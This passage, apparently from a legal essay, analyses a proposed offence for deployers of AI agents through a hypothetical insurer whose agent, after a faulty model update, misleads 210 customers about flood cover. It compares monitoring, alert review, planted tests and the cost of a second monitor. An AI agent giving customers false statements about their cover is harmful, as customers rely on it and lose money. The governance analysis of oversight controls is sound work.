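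Judge Learned Hand held the tugs' owner liable anyway. He accepted that common practice is usually reasonable, but said that a whole industry "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices" and that courts must decide what is required. A suitable radio was inexpensive and fairly reliable.

The House of Lords took a similar view of common practice in *Cavanagh v Ulster Weaving* (1960), in which a labourer carrying cement fell from a roof. An expert testified that the working arrangements followed good practice in the trade, and nobody contradicted him. The Lords held that his evidence did not prevent the jury from finding the employer negligent.

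Both were civil cases, so neither decides what a criminal court would consider reasonable. But they are consistent with the Home Office's position that following its guidance does not guarantee the defence. Common practice would still count as evidence. The Serious Fraud Office says firms should review information from their own sector when they monitor their fraud procedures.

AI agents are so new that their deployers have hardly any settled practice to appeal to. If most insurers left their monitors' alerts unread for a month, that would show only that most insurers were careless. By the same reasoning, a court could demand a control that almost nobody was using, which is a risk for honest firms. The facts of *The T.J. Hooper* suggest some limits on such demands, since the radio was cheap, reliable and already on sale, and storms were a familiar danger. An automated monitor arguably meets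 all these conditions for an insurer whose agent is known to make false statements. The case for requiring hash-chained logs is weaker while their technical standards remain unsettled.

### Two insurers with the same policy

Suppose Parliament enacted the offence that Slabe proposes and extended it to deployers. An update to the model behind the example insurer's agent introduces a fault, and the agent starts sending the approved paragraph on flood cover to customers whose policies exclude floods. It misleads 210 customers, who lose £2,000 each, or £420,000 in total. The statute sets a loss threshold of £250,000 and aggregates related losses.

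Two versions of the insurer, one careless and one careful, could have the same monitor and the same written policy. The policy requires a person to approve any explanation of cover that the agent gives in its own words, reviewers to read alerts promptly, and managers to reassess the risk after each model update.

| | Careless insurer | Careful insurer |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent on each approval | Four seconds | About two minutes |
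| Risk assessment | Older than the last three model updates | Revised after the first two updates; the third arrived without notice |
| Planted tests | None | 88% detected |
| Response to the fault | Alerts waited six weeks | Agent suspended on day three |
| False statements | 5 a day for 42 days, or 210 | 90 a day for 56 hours, or 210 |

The harm is identical only because the careful insurer had a much worse fault, which misled 18 times as many customers a day.

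The prosecution could prove its case against either insurer without much difficulty. The agent's conduct caused the losses, the total is above the threshold, and the prosecution doesn't have to prove dishonesty. The trial would be about whether the insurer could prove that it took reasonable precautions and exercised due diligence.

The careless insurer would struggle to defend its risk assessment. It could argue that the vendor gave no notice of the third update, which caused the fault. But it did nothing when notified of the other two, so there is little reason to think a third notice would have made a difference. The careful insurer had followed its policy and could show that its contract required notice. The prosecution might ask why the vendor could change the model without the insurer's permission. That is a reasonable criticism, though a customer of ordinary size may not have been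 able to negotiate better terms.

The careless insurer has a better argument about approvals than it first appears, because the false statements used approved wording that did not need a reviewer's permission. Slower approvals would not have prevented any of them. The prosecution would answer that four-second approvals show how the insurer treated its own policy. The Home Office expects procedures to be "effectively implemented and enforced", in the words of the Serious Fraud Office's summary. Even if the jury accepted the insurer's argument about causation, it would still have to consider the alerts.

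The careless insurer would probably lose because it did not read its monitor's alerts. The monitor worked, flagging four or five of the false statements every day. Reading all the alerts for those six weeks would have cost about £7,500 in reviewers' time. If the insurer had read the first day's alerts and suspended the agent that evening, it would have prevented 205 false statements and saved customers £410,000.

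The insurer's lawyers could say that the board had adopted a sound policy and that a few reviewers had failed to follow it. Courts sometimes excuse an employer for a junior employee's isolated mistake, as in the case of the careless gas fitter. But six weeks of unread alerts is not an isolated mistake, and the Serious Fraud Office would expect a separate check that staff were following the procedure. Showing that other insurers were just as slow would not help much either.

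The careful insurer has good evidence of how well its monitor detects false statements. The prosecution could point out that the monitor missed 12% of the planted statements, and ask who wrote them and whether they were too easy to detect. But missed statements did not cause most of this harm, because the monitor was flagging about 81 of the 90 false statements a day.

The main problem was the delay in stopping the agent. The fault began at 2 a.m. on a Saturday, and the insurer's reviewers did not work at weekends. They found it on Monday morning and suspended the agent at 10 a.m. A reviewer working for two hours on each weekend day would have cost £120 a weekend, or £6,240 a year. If that reviewer had stopped the agent by 11 a.m. on Saturday, it would have made about 35 false statements instead of 210, saving customers £350,000. On these figures, weekend review would have been worth its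 cost even if such a fault happened only once in 50 years. Software that suspended answers about floods when the number of flags doubled would have been cheaper still. The prosecutor would surely ask whether the insurer had ever planted a test on a Saturday.

The insurer could reply that it had to choose its precautions without knowing when a fault would occur or how large it would be. It had tested its controls, kept its risk assessment up to date and stopped the agent within about an hour of its staff returning to work. One gap does not necessarily make a working programme unreasonable.

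The wording of the statute could decide the case. Slabe first describes the defence as "reasonable precautions" with due diligence, and later as "all reasonable care". Under the first description, the careful insurer would probably succeed, although a jury could reasonably disagree. The word "all" would make the missing weekend reviewer much more damaging, because the prosecution would need to identify only one reasonable precaution the insurer had not taken.

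If the careful insurer were convicted, its efforts could still reduce the sentence. The existing guideline for failing to prevent bribery treats a company as less culpable if it made some effort that fell short of a defence. A new offence would need its own guideline, but a similar rule would make sense. For the careless insurer, the more useful penalties might be the orders Slabe has in mind, which could withdraw an AI system or make the company build a compliance programme under supervision.

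### When a second monitor is worth its cost

The careful insurer might also have to explain why it had only one monitor. Suppose that in an ordinary month, with 20 false statements, a second monitor would raise recall from 90% to 97% and cost £3,000, including the extra reviewing. The insurer would catch another 1.4 false statements a month, for a total of 19.4 instead of 18. Two independent monitors, each with 90% recall, would catch 99% between them, but real ones are likely to miss some of the same statements.

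Whether the insurer should buy it depends on how much each false statement costs a customer.

| Loss per false statement | Losses prevented a month | Cost as a multiple of losses prevented |
|---|---|---|
| £5,000 | £7,000 | 0.4 |
| £2,000 | £2,800 | 1.1 |
| £900 | £1,260 | 2.4 |

At £5,000, the insurer would struggle to justify omitting the second monitor, because it would be refusing to spend £3,000 to save its customers £7,000. *The T.J. Hooper* suggests that it could not defend itself by showing that other insurers also used only one monitor.

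At £900, the second monitor fails a plain cost-benefit test, and a court applying an ordinary standard of reasonableness should accept the insurer's decision. The gross disproportion test from workplace safety law might still require the monitor, because a cost of 2.4 times the benefit may not be *grossly* disproportionate.

At the £2,000 used in the rest of this example, the cost slightly exceeds the benefit. The break-even point is about £2,140, so a small error in the insurer's estimate could reverse the result. The recall estimate is also uncertain. To reliably tell 90% recall from 97%, the insurer would need to plant roughly 200 false statements for each arrangement, and it should do this before relying on the vendor's figures.

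An average loss can also hide how badly some customers fare. An average of £900 could mean that every misled customer loses £900, or that 99 lose nothing and one loses £90,000 when their house floods. The calculation comes out the same either way, but a jury would probably expect more care from an insurer that knew its agent could leave someone unable to repair their home.
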